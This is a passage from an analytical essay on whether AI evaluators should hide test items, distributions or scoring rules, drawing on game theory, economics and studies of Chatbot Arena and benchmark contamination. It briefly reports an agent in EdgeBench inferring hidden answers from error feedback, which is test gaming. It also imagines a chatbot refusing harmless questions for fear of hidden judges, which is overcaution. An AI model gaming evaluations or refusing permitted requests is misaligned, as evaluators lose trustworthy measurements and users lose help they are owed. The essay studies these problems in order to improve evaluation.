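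Ai and colleagues hid the items and the scoring rule, so this is only indirect evidence about hiding a distribution. Their other task, packing circles as efficiently as possible, fits the 2011 argument well. Reading the evaluator's code changed the score by less than 1%. The evaluator scored the very arrangement the user wanted, so there was nothing to overfit.

### A hidden distribution or a published mixture

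Suppose the marketplace evaluator now says that the test will represent either a quiet market or a nervous one, but keeps secret which one. The quiet market has the original weights of 0.6 for calm days, 0.3 for demand shocks and 0.1 for cascades. In the nervous market, those weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet market | 0.915 | 0.907 |
| Nervous market | 0.641 | 0.881 |
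| Secret choice, either equally likely | 0.778 | 0.894 |
| Published mixture (0.45, 0.25, 0.30) | 0.778 | 0.894 |

A developer who thinks the two markets equally likely expects 0.778 from A and 0.894 from B, and so submits B. If q is the probability of the nervous market, A's expected lead over B is 0.008 − 0.248q, so the developer would choose B even if q were only about 4%, since the lead turns negative once q passes about 3%.

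This looks like a success for secrecy, but the last row shows that the evaluator could have got the same result by announcing a fifty-fifty mixture of the two markets. The numbers match because an agent's expected score is a weighted average of its pass rates, and it makes no difference whether we average the two scores or average the weights first. If s(x) is the agent's score on day x and the developer has any set of beliefs about µ, then

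E[Σ µ(x)·s(x)] = Σ E[µ(x)]·s(x)

The developer prefers B because 30% of the days in the mixture have cascades, and that preference doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. An evaluator who worries that cascades may be more common than they are in the records can put more of them in the test and say so.

The equality assumes that the developer cares about the average score. A pass mark instead favours publishing the mixture. Suppose the mark is 0.89 and the test is long enough for luck not to matter. If the choice of market is secret, both agents pass in the quiet market and fail in the nervous one, so the developer has no reason to prefer B. With the published mixture, B passes and A fails.

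Publishing the mixture also improves the measurement. If one company submits A, another submits B, and the evaluator secretly uses the quiet market's weights, A still wins by 0.8 points. Hiding the weights may change what developers build, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between existing agents. To help the buyer, the evaluator needs to include more cascades in the test.

### What secrecy adds beyond breadth

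Sometimes the evaluator cannot write the distribution down. The marketplace evaluator might have 3,000 recorded days from real markets but no program that generates realistic new ones. Whiteson and colleagues say an advantage of the secret methodology is that it needs only sample environments for tuning and testing, not an explicit Θ or µ. The evaluator could release 500 of the days for tuning and test on the rest. Publishing the full distribution would mean publishing all the days, which developers could then memorise.

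Secrecy can also help when developers know something about the target that the evaluator doesn't. Suppose a company knows from years of its own trading records that cascades happen on 30% of days. If the evaluator publishes the mistaken figure of 10%, the company will score higher by ignoring its records and building A. If the evaluator hides the figure, the company's best guess may be that the test resembles the real market, in which case it will build B. I think this is the best argument for hiding a distribution. A broad mixture would also work, but only if the evaluator already suspected that 10% was too low.

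The same reliance on guesswork can fail. A developer who is 98% sure that the test represents a quiet market will build A, whatever the evaluator wanted the secrecy to achieve. If the evaluator publishes the mixture, developers don't have to guess.

The developer may also be able to infer the market from the tuning set. According to their slides, Whiteson and colleagues intended the tuning environments to be a sample from G. Suppose the developer starts with even odds on the two markets and receives three calm days and two demand shocks. Such a sample is 18 times as likely in the quiet market, so the chance of the nervous one falls to about 5%, which is still high enough to justify building B. One more calm day brings the chance below 3%, and the developer switches to A. With 25 tuning days, as in the 2011 experiment, a typical sample from the quiet market might have 15 calm days, 7 shocks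 and 3 cascades. The odds in favor of the quiet market are then more than 4,000 to 1, which leaves hardly any uncertainty to protect against overfitting.

Real generators have many more parameters than this, so a small sample leaves more about the distribution unknown. An evaluator could also release equal numbers of each kind of day, which would show developers what a cascade looks like without showing how often one occurs.

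A developer who is properly uncertain may still train an agent that isn't. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map of the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and it would do better to look through the windows unless it reads at least 95% of new maps correctly.

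The best agent for unseen environments therefore has to do well across every environment consistent with its training data, much as Whiteson and colleagues want the developer to do. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues prove that an agent's average performance across those environments, weighted by their probabilities, equals its expected performance in the real test if the initial beliefs about the environment were correct. They also trained an ensemble of agents to approximate this hedging, and it outperformed standard methods on several computer-generated video games. So secrecy gives the developer a reason to hedge, but the developer still needs a training method that can do it.

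In a third case, one distribution persists through a whole run. If the evaluator instead draws every day independently from the published mixture, a cascade yesterday doesn't help an agent predict tomorrow, and the agent does best by behaving like B every day. But if the market stays quiet or nervous for a month, the agent can use the first days to work out which it is, then behave like A in a quiet market and like B in a nervous one. This raises the average score only from 0.894 to at most 0.898, because B is already almost as good as A in the quiet market.

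The gain can be much larger, as in a second example from the zookeeper paper, where an agent guesses the name of the object in a picture until it is right, losing a point for each mistake. A standard learning program that gets a new picture wrong will repeat that answer indefinitely, so an agent that rules out each failed answer does far better. Both agents get the training pictures right the first time, so only new pictures reveal the difference.

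This is why Whiteson and colleagues insist that τ cannot be flattened into a single distribution. The days within a meta-trial all come from the same Gᵢ, so early days carry information about later ones, and a flat mixture destroys that information. Testing agents in a persistent market therefore requires long runs, but the evaluator can publish that design in full. The main obstacle may be training agents to exploit that persistence. Packer and colleagues tried a method that lets an agent learn about its environment over several episodes before the environment changes. The method was difficult to train, and with the same training resources it never matched the ordinary algorithms.

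### A test that is new to the developer

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, gave a different reason for secrecy in 2019. He argued that high skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. The test cases should be new to the developer as well as the system, since a developer who anticipates them can build in the solutions. Chollet calls the ability to handle such cases developer-aware generalization.

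A fresh trading day from a public generator is new to the agent, but the developer has already studied the kinds of day the generator can produce. By Chollet's standard, a high score might therefore reflect the developer's cleverness more than the agent's. That isn't a problem for someone buying an agent for a well-understood market, who should be pleased if the developer has foreseen every kind of day. But finding out how the agent would cope with a kind of crisis that nobody has thought of requires a test that the developer couldn't foresee either.

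Keeping the distribution hidden is difficult. In 2009 Whiteson and colleagues considered requiring programs to cope with an arbitrary, unknown distribution. They decided against it as a basis for benchmarks because researchers would gradually learn the distribution and build algorithms that suited only that distribution. They proposed instead to measure robustness to a known distribution broad enough to cover whatever kinds of robustness mattered. Their 2011 proposal brings back the unknown distribution, but mainly for one-time contests.

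A single published score can reveal the distribution. Suppose the developer knows from practice that agent A passes about 98% of days without a cascade and 30% of days with one. If c is the share of days with a cascade, A's score should be about 0.98 − 0.68c. When the evaluator reports 0.915, the developer can conclude that c is a little under 10% and tune the next agent accordingly. AI agents can make such inferences themselves. During the development of *EdgeBench* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, one agent worked out the hidden answers from the errors reported on repeated submissions, and the benchmark's makers introduced limits on feedback and submissions.

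Hiding the test cases doesn't guarantee that success comes from general ability. ARC is now in its third version, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) still warns that a system can reach high accuracy by exploiting regularities specific to the benchmark.

### The cost of keeping the secret

Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the distribution prevents developers from running the official test themselves, so they need a neutral third party whom everyone trusts. This is manageable in a competition, where one group can keep the distribution secret while it tests all the agents at about the same time. Comparing agents across years is probably infeasible, because the distribution would have to stay secret the whole time.

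The evaluator could choose a new hidden distribution each year, but then a rise in score from 0.85 to 0.90 might mean only that this year's test had fewer cascades. Running frozen copies of the old agents on the new test would solve this, if their developers allow it. That is easier with a program on the evaluator's own computer than with a commercial model that its developer may withdraw.

Testing a commercial model creates another problem, because the evaluator has to send the private questions over the internet to the company that runs it, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out. The evaluator must trust the company not to change its data-handling policies and everyone who works with the questions not to make mistakes. Outside researchers also can't reproduce results on private questions. As a compromise, some evaluators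 publish part of the test. Half of the FACTS Grounding test set is public, for example, so outsiders can study that half and compare a model's scores on the two halves.

The open methodology avoids most of this. Trashchenkov requires a fresh private seed for each official round of the power-engineering benchmark, because a disclosed seed is useless, so later agents can take new problems from the same public generator. In June 2026 three agents averaged between 0.951 and 0.973 on the public problems and between 0.973 and 1.000 on newly generated ones, which gave no sign that they had merely memorised the public set.

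Those scores also show how an open test becomes less useful. The best agents are so close to the maximum that evaluators can barely tell them apart. In 2009, Whiteson and colleagues suggested adding harder environments to Θ, but this changes the distribution, so evaluators can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones.

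## Game theory and economics: when an evaluator can announce its method

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Cryptographers now take this to mean that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but it can't quickly change a cipher built into thousands of machines. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore favours secrets that are small and easy to replace.

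### Seeds and keys

A public generator with a secret seed follows the same plan. The seed is short, few people need to know it, and the evaluator can pick a new one for every round. A hidden distribution is more like a secret cipher, because if it leaks, the evaluator has to design a new one.

A seed is easier to protect than an encryption key in one respect, because it only has to stay secret until developers have frozen their systems. A key has to stay secret for as long as the messages it encrypts are sensitive, which may be decades.

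But a seed also hides much less than a cipher key does. Someone who knows a good cipher but not the key learns practically nothing about a message's contents, whereas a developer who has the generator but not the seed can still study the distribution. The marketplace evaluator could therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle fully and still recommend agent A, which collapses in a selling cascade.

A codebreaker who can read messages using only public knowledge has broken the cipher, but a developer who uses public knowledge to do well on a test may only have fitted the agent to its job.

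### Announcing a random test

Game theory gives a precise condition under which publishing the method does no harm. Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A player who rolls a die to choose each move with equal probability can tell the opponent so, and the opponent will still win no more often than before. If the player also announced the result of the roll before moving, the opponent could pick the winning move.

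This works because the player has already allowed for a well-informed opponent. Let p be the evaluator's probabilities of choosing each test, q the developer's probabilities of choosing each way to prepare, and u(p, q) the evaluator's average payoff. The best p is the one that achieves

V = max over p of [min over q of u(p, q)]

The inner minimum is the lowest payoff that a developer who knows p can force on the evaluator. The evaluator chose p to make this minimum as high as possible, so announcing p can't push the payoff below V. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the developer also has a q that keeps the payoff from exceeding V, even without knowing p. The evaluator therefore gains nothing by hiding p from a developer who plays well.

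A player can announce its probabilities without loss only if they are the best ones. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time loses by saying so, because the opponent will switch to paper. If an evaluator would be worse off after publishing its probabilities, it chose the wrong ones or the game isn't zero-sum.

Announcing the method can be an advantage when interests are only partly opposed. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) studies police and air marshals who must protect many targets with few people. The defender commits to a random patrol plan, and the attacker observes the plan before picking a target. Los Angeles International Airport has used a program built on this idea to place its checkpoints and dog patrols.

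Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate the value of commitment with a small abstract game whose payoffs also suit a developer and an evaluator. The evaluator's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Developer patches cheaply | Developer repairs properly |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap test** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Thorough test** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The thorough test lowers the evaluator's payoff by one point whatever the developer does, so without a commitment the evaluator will always run the less thorough test. The developer foresees this and patches, and the evaluator gets 1. If the evaluator instead announces that it will run the thorough test with 51% probability, the developer expects 0.49 from patching and 0.51 from repairing. It therefore repairs, and the evaluator's average payoff rises to 2.49.

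The announcement works only if the developer believes it. Once the repairs are done, the evaluator would save money by running the cheap test, and if the developer expects this, it will go back to patching. The evaluator can prevent this by letting a public random number decide which test to run, much as the SMT contest uses a stock index to choose its problems.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, argue that inspections are a natural setting for leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. In some of these games, the announcement deters every violation while the inspector has inspections left.

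An inspector doesn't always know whether an attacker can see the inspection plan. In many security games this makes no difference, because the best plan to announce is also an equilibrium plan when the attacker can't see it. Korzhyk and colleagues prove this for games in which the attacker hits only one target and patrols can skip any of their stops. The result can fail for air marshals, who have to fly complete round trips, and it often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once. A developer who leaves several faults unrepaired looks more like an attacker with several targets, so evaluators can't assume the result applies to them. They can rely on the more general result that a leader who can commit to a plan the opponent sees does at least as well as in any equilibrium without commitment, provided that the opponent breaks ties in the leader's favour.

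### Ten failures and six repairs

Suppose a trading agent can fail in ten ways, such as selling one phone to two buyers or joining a cascade of panicked trades. All ten are equally common and equally harmful, and the developer has time to repair six. The agent always passes on the types of failure that the developer has repaired and always fails on the other four, so its real performance is 60% whichever six the developer picks.

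| How the evaluator picks the types to test | Expected score | Real performance |
|---|---|---|
| Even draw from all ten, announced | 60% | 60% |
| Even draw from all ten, secret | 60% | 60% |
| Six particular types, announced | 100% | 60% |
| Six particular types, secret | 60% | 60% |
| Six types drawn at random after freezing, method announced | 60% | 60% |

The developer wants to maximize the amount by which the score exceeds real performance, and the evaluator wants to minimize it, so on this point they are playing a zero-sum game. The evaluator's best strategy is the even draw. Whatever weights the ten types have, provided they add up to 1, a developer who knows them will repair the six heaviest types and score their sum. That sum is always at least 0.6, and it is exactly 0.6 only if all ten weights are equal. Any uneven weighting therefore inflates the score of a developer who knows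 the weights.

With a secret list, there is a 60% chance that the developer repaired any given one of the six tested types, so the agent passes on 3.6 of the six on average. This assumes that the developer knows nothing about the list. A developer who finds out four of the six will repair those four and guess at the rest, which raises the expected score to 78%. One detailed report of results could reveal the whole list. An evaluator who draws six new types after each freeze avoids this problem, because last year's list doesn't help the developer predict this year's.

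Testing only six of the ten types makes the score noisier. Of the 210 possible lists, the agent scores 100% on one and 33% on fifteen. More test days of the same six types won't reduce the noise, since it comes from the choice of types. An evaluator who can test all ten should do so.

### Where the example stops working

In the example, every repair costs the developer the same. If four of the failures are instead very expensive to fix, every developer will repair the other six. A draw from all ten types still gives an accurate score of 60%, but a secret list may not. Failures that are easy to simulate may also be easy to repair, so an evaluator who picks six convenient types could pick the six that everybody has fixed. All the agents would then score 100% without any leak. Even an accurate test would leave buyers with agents that all share the same four faults. To change that, the evaluator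 would have to give the expensive failures extra weight, and the score would no longer equal real performance.

Some failures may be impossible to test. If the evaluator can simulate only eight of the ten types and says which, the developer will choose all six repairs from those eight and score 75%. Drawing types at random after the freeze doesn't help, because the other two can never be drawn. Hiding which types are missing brings the expected score back to 60%, at least until developers notice that two types of failure never lower their score.

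The developer and the evaluator also share some interests, since neither wants an agent that seriously harms its users. If the evaluator knows from accident reports that one failure is far worse than the others, telling developers will get it fixed sooner. In a zero-sum game a player never gains by helping the other, but an evaluator may want the system to improve more than it wants an accurate score.

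### When to announce what will be tested

The developer in the ten-failure example makes six repairs under any test, but in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) considers people who choose how much work to do. He compares testing them to policing a road when the police can watch only part of it. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police hide, drivers slow down everywhere, unless the risk of a fine is too small to deter them, in which case they speed everywhere.

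The same reasoning applies to school examinations. Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics and the examination covers 20. A pupil loses 10 points for each examined topic they haven't learned. Learning a topic takes effort equivalent to 1 point for a strong pupil and 5 for a weak one. If the teacher hides which topics will be examined, each has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so the expected loss from not learning it is 2 points. That is enough to make the strong pupil study, but not the weak one.

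| | Strong pupil learns | Weak pupil learns |
|---|---|---|
| Topics announced | 20 | 20 |
| Topics hidden | 100 | 0 |

Lazear concludes that teachers should tell pupils who find learning difficult exactly what the test requires, and give more able pupils a vaguer standard. If the whole class takes the same exam, hiding the topics increases total learning as long as more than a fifth of the pupils are strong, but the weak ones learn nothing. The teacher could still get weak pupils to study everything while keeping the topics hidden, either by setting a penalty of more than 25 points for not knowing a tested topic or by testing more than half of the syllabus.

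Lazear's teacher hides only the items. Pupils know how much of the syllabus the examination covers and that any topic could come up, so this is equivalent to a public generator with a secret seed. For evaluators who use one, the model suggests that a large company may respond to an unpredictable test by repairing everything, while a small one, for which each repair is expensive, may decide that preparing isn't worthwhile. In that case, a published list of requirements would lead the small company to repair more.

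### Hiding the weights

The idea that an unpredictable examination makes people study everything goes back at least to 1830, when Jeremy Bentham wanted civil service candidates not to know which part of the field their test would cover, thereby "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, quote Bentham and then examine the drawbacks of this kind of uncertainty.

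In their model, an employer wants a worker to divide effort fairly evenly between two tasks, but only the worker knows which task is easier for them. The employer measures performance on both, with some random error. If both tasks earn the same rate of pay, the worker puts all the effort into the easier one. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve this, because a contract that pays extra for task 1, meant for workers who find it hard, is even more attractive to those who find it easy.

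The employer can instead announce that a coin flip, made after the work is done, will decide which task counts for more. A worker who has neglected one task might then lose a lot of pay, so a worker who dislikes risk has reason to do some of both.

Let λ be the cost of effort on the harder task relative to the easier one, r the worker's aversion to risk, and β the rate of pay. In the simplest case, where only the task chosen by the coin flip earns anything, the gap between the two efforts is

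gap = ln(λ) / (rβ)

as long as the worker does some of each. Suppose the harder task costs 20% more effort and β is 1. With r at 4, the harder task gets about 80% as much effort as the easier one. With r at 1 it gets about 40%, and below roughly 0.4 the worker ignores it completely.

The earlier finding that a hidden distribution and a published mixture give developers the same incentives assumed that developers care only about their average score. The coin flip is an exception because the worker also fears a bad result. A worker who cared only about average pay would treat the coin flip like a published contract with equal weights, and would neglect the harder task under both.

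The worker also has to be paid for bearing that risk, so secrecy isn't always worth its price. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract is better for the employer if any one of these conditions holds:

- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier.
- The worker isn't averse enough to risk for the coin flip to produce any effort on the harder task.
- Balance matters less to the employer than the difference in cost matters to the worker.

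The coin flip is better when the employer strongly values balance and the worker's private preference is slight. It is also better when the worker is very averse to risk and the measurements are accurate, or when the errors on the two tasks tend to go in the same direction. In that last case, weighting the tasks equally would barely average out the errors, so the employer loses little by giving one more weight.

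The employer in Ederer and colleagues' model hides only which of two sets of weights a coin flip has chosen for the scoring rule. The worker knows both tasks and both possible pay formulas in advance. An extension of the model comes closer to hiding items, because the job has many tasks and the employer measures and rewards a random few. Rewarding fewer tasks has much the same effect as making the two sets of weights more unequal. It encourages the worker to balance effort across tasks but exposes them to more risk.

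How many kinds of failure AI developers try to cover depends a lot on how much they fear a bad result. A start-up whose only product must pass one test probably has more reason to cover every kind than a large company that can try again with its next model.

### A regulator with a secret model

The worker in that model knows more than the employer about the cost of the work. Similarly, a bank often knows more than its regulator about how risky its own investments are. In a stress test, the regulator uses a statistical model to predict how much a bank would lose in a crisis. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, ask whether the regulator should let banks see this model before the test.

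Leitner and Williams (2020), the full working version of the paper, set out the following sequence:

1. The regulator announces a pass mark and says what, if anything, it will reveal about its model's predictions.
2. The bank learns the true value ω that a risky asset would have in a crisis. The regulator sees only its model's prediction s, which is usually higher when ω is higher but can be wrong.
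3. The regulator reveals what it promised to reveal.
4. The bank buys either the risky asset or a safe one.
5. The regulator runs the test. A bank with the safe asset always passes. A bank with the risky asset passes if s reaches the pass mark. Otherwise it has to swap the asset for the safe one and bear a cost c.

The bank gains u(ω) from the risky asset if it passes the test. It always prefers this asset because it doesn't pay the full cost of a crisis, but society benefits from the asset only if ω is high enough.

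If the regulator reveals s, the bank knows whether it would pass. It buys the risky asset whenever the answer is yes, even if it knows that the model has made a mistake and the asset is terrible. In Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a short account of the work, Leitner and Williams compare a favourable prediction to a green light. If the regulator keeps s secret, the bank has to estimate its chance of passing, p, and buys the risky asset only if

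p·u(ω) − (1 − p)·c ≥ 0

Since p is higher for better assets, the bank buys only those above some threshold. Fear of failing stops it from buying the worst assets, but may also stop it from buying some good ones.

An invented example shows both effects. Of 300 assets, 100 are bad, 100 are fair and 100 are good. Each one that a bank buys and keeps is worth −3, +2 or +3 to society, respectively. The regulator's model sorts the assets into three grades, with some errors.

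| | Strong | Borderline | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bad assets | 6 | 8 | 86 |
| 100 fair assets | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 good assets | 80 | 10 | 10 |

A hard test passes only strong grades, and an easy test passes borderline ones too. A bank gains 1 by passing with a risky asset and loses 1.5 by failing, so when the grades are secret it needs at least a 60% chance of passing. The total value to society is then:

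| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Grades revealed | 322 | 368 |
| Grades secret | 240 | 410 |

With the hard test, secrecy does more harm than good. It deters banks from buying bad assets, but fair ones have only a 50% chance of passing, so banks avoid those too. The easy test raises that chance to 70%, and banks start buying fair assets again. They still avoid bad ones, which have only a 14% chance. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that a regulator who can set the pass mark freely always does better with full secrecy and a suitable mark than with full disclosure and any mark.

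The proof assumes that the regulator can choose a pass mark to suit the bank. Suppose half of the banks don't mind failing and half can't accept any risk of it. When the grades are secret, the bold banks buy everything and the timid ones buy nothing risky, whatever the pass mark. In the example, secrecy with the easy test yields 184, compared with 368 if the regulator reveals the grades. Leitner and Williams show that disclosure can be better than secrecy whenever banks differ enough and have to take the same test. Evaluators of AI systems are often in this position because they set a single pass mark for start-ups and large companies.

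### Partial disclosure

The regulator can also reveal some grades and hide others. If the law requires the hard test, the regulator in the example can publish a list of the assets that its model grades as weak. Banks avoid those and worry less about the rest. A fair asset that isn't on the list has a 71% chance of passing, so banks buy it, while a bad one has only a 43% chance. The total rises to 340, which is higher than under either full secrecy or full disclosure.

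When banks have little fear of failing, the regulator should reveal the best grades instead. Suppose a failure costs a bank only about 0.11, so it will buy a risky asset even with a 10% chance of passing. If the grades are secret, the easy test yields 368, because banks buy everything, and the hard test yields 340, because it rejects too many good assets. The regulator does better by running the easy test and promising to tell banks whenever an asset has a strong grade. If a bank with a bad asset hears nothing, its chance of passing drops from 14% to 8.5%, so it doesn't buy. The total rises to 392, even though banks buy the six bad assets that the model mistakenly grades as strong.

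Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure of this kind can be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk, or when a shortage of capital does society little harm. But the regulator has to keep its promise to disclose. Once it sees a strong grade, it would rather say nothing, because silence makes banks more careful.

An earlier version, Leitner and Williams (2017), also considers the case where a failed test harms society as well as the bank. If the harm to society is large enough, the regulator should reveal its prediction, because banks that know they would fail won't try. Revealing it can also be best when banks hardly mind failing, since secrecy would produce many failures and deter few bad investments.

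The Federal Reserve has published its models' results for some hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warn that such samples may also lead banks to hold similar portfolios, because banks can predict how the test will treat those portfolios. One shock could then hurt many banks at once.

In all of these versions, the regulator hides its prediction or one of the numbers that go into it, so the secret is part of the scoring rule. The pass mark is public, and the bank chooses the asset itself. We can therefore learn little from the model about hiding test items or their distribution. The closest match among AI tests is AILuminate, which keeps the language models that judge chatbots' replies confidential. The equivalent of underinvestment would be a chatbot refusing harmless questions about medicines or knives in case the hidden judges mark its answers down. The equivalent of Leitner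 and Williams's first remedy would be a more lenient grade boundary.

How much secrecy helps also depends on how accurate the regulator's model is. Leitner and Williams construct examples with a fixed pass mark in which secrecy is better if the model is moderately accurate, and disclosure is better if it is very accurate or very inaccurate. A very accurate model passes hardly any bad assets, so a bank that knows its predictions has little to exploit. When the model is very inaccurate, the fear of failing deters good investments about as much as bad ones.

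## Experiments: training on material that resembles the test

Developers seldom obtain a hidden test, but they often have something like it, such as questions from a similar test or a record of what users asked in the last round. Several groups have trained language models on such material to see how much it raises the score. To tell whether the model has also become better at its intended task, researchers have to measure it on the target distribution, or at least on another test of the same skill, and few of these experiments do that well.

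### How companies collect Arena prompts

Chatbot Arena looks hard to prepare for because it has no fixed list of items to leak. A visitor types whatever they like, two anonymous chatbots answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which each chatbot has a strength, and one with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a/(a + b).

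Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies can still collect large samples of the test by taking part. When a company runs its own model, Arena sends the visitors' prompts to the company's servers, and the company can keep them all. If someone else hosts the model, its developer can ask for only a fifth of the data. A company also collects more prompts if it enters more models or if Arena picks its models more often. When Cohere went from one private model to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 30%.

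Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat each other. In a sample of 197,217 conversations, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by a fifth on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The mix changes over longer periods, so a company with a steady supply of recent prompts has an advantage over one with an old sample. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

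### Does Arena data make a better chatbot?

Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helps by fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They made three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each version was trained on about 166,000 examples, with a different share from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

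Singh and colleagues then tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena visitors. GPT-4o, in place of human voters, compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
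| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, or 112% of its starting value. The second figure, which got most of the attention, depends on the choice of opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the first version had won 50% of the time, the same improvement would have raised the win rate to about 76%, a relative gain of 53%. That would still be a very large effect for a change in the training mixture, especially as the researchers did not try to find the best settings.

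Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so the experiment shows nothing about scores from human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on samples from a distribution raises scores on other prompts from it, but weaker evidence about how far a company could climb the real leaderboard.

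Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, but MMLU is a poor stand-in for the target distribution, which is whatever users want from a chatbot in ordinary life. Training on people's chats with a bot would hardly teach a model more chemistry or law, and few people use a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions. Training on Arena's prompts therefore counts as fitting the target rather than overfitting only if Arena's visitors are typical users. There are signs that they aren't. Singh and colleagues describe the visitors as leaning towards developers, and in one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. To settle the matter, someone would have to show the three versions' answers to people who don't use Arena.

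### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can also use Arena to choose between finished models. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested there between January and March 2025, when it was about to release Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested. According to the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company with 27 versions published one model, which entered the leaderboard in second place.

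The researchers tried this themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the first result is what chance would produce. But a company that may publish the higher-scoring of two copies benefits from chance. The size of the benefit is disputed. In simulations, Singh and colleagues estimated it at about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. Arena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which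 disappears as new votes come in.

New votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. If Arena's visitors really do prefer one of 27 versions, they will keep preferring it. Arena sees this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. But the public may not get the version that suits Arena best. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model tested on Arena was customised for human preference. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard.

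Arena first replied to the paper that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Willison objected that this missed the point, since a company could still enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. Testing unreleased models was common by then. *Celebrating Community Impact*, published under Arena's earlier name, LMArena, counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside some 400 public ones.

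Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena marks a score as preliminary if the votes came in before the model's release, until there are enough new ones. Companies that publish a score before releasing the model must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. But every company may still test several private versions, and Arena reports those results only to the company, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish them all.

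Under the policy, Arena also shares conversations from these private tests with the developers, expressly to help them improve their models. An older version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, limited what could be shared to 20% of the votes, while the current one gives no figure.

### Learning the format of a test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for the effects of such preparation in models that companies had already released. They had introduced the idea of training on the test task in 2024 and suspected that it explained much of the recent progress on benchmarks. They studied 56 base models, which have been through only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as mixing instructions and questions into the pretraining data, or choosing that data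 by its effect on benchmark scores.

Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers estimated the gap at equal compute. Their equation for a model's accuracy is

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

where C is the compute used in pretraining, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

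Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same extra training. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap fell to around half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

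They also created the gap on purpose by training only the older models on this material. The trained copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' actual lead over the older ones.

The study also changed the format of the questions. MMLU normally lists four answers and asks the model to pick one. In cloze evaluation, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this format, the newer models' advantage on MMLU almost disappeared. They were better at multiple-choice questions, but they didn't seem to have learned more than older models trained with the same compute.

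The reverse happened with HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Evaluators normally use the cloze format for both, and in that format the older and newer models scored about the same. When the same items were rewritten as multiple-choice questions, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. If those models had memorised the items, they should have led in both formats.

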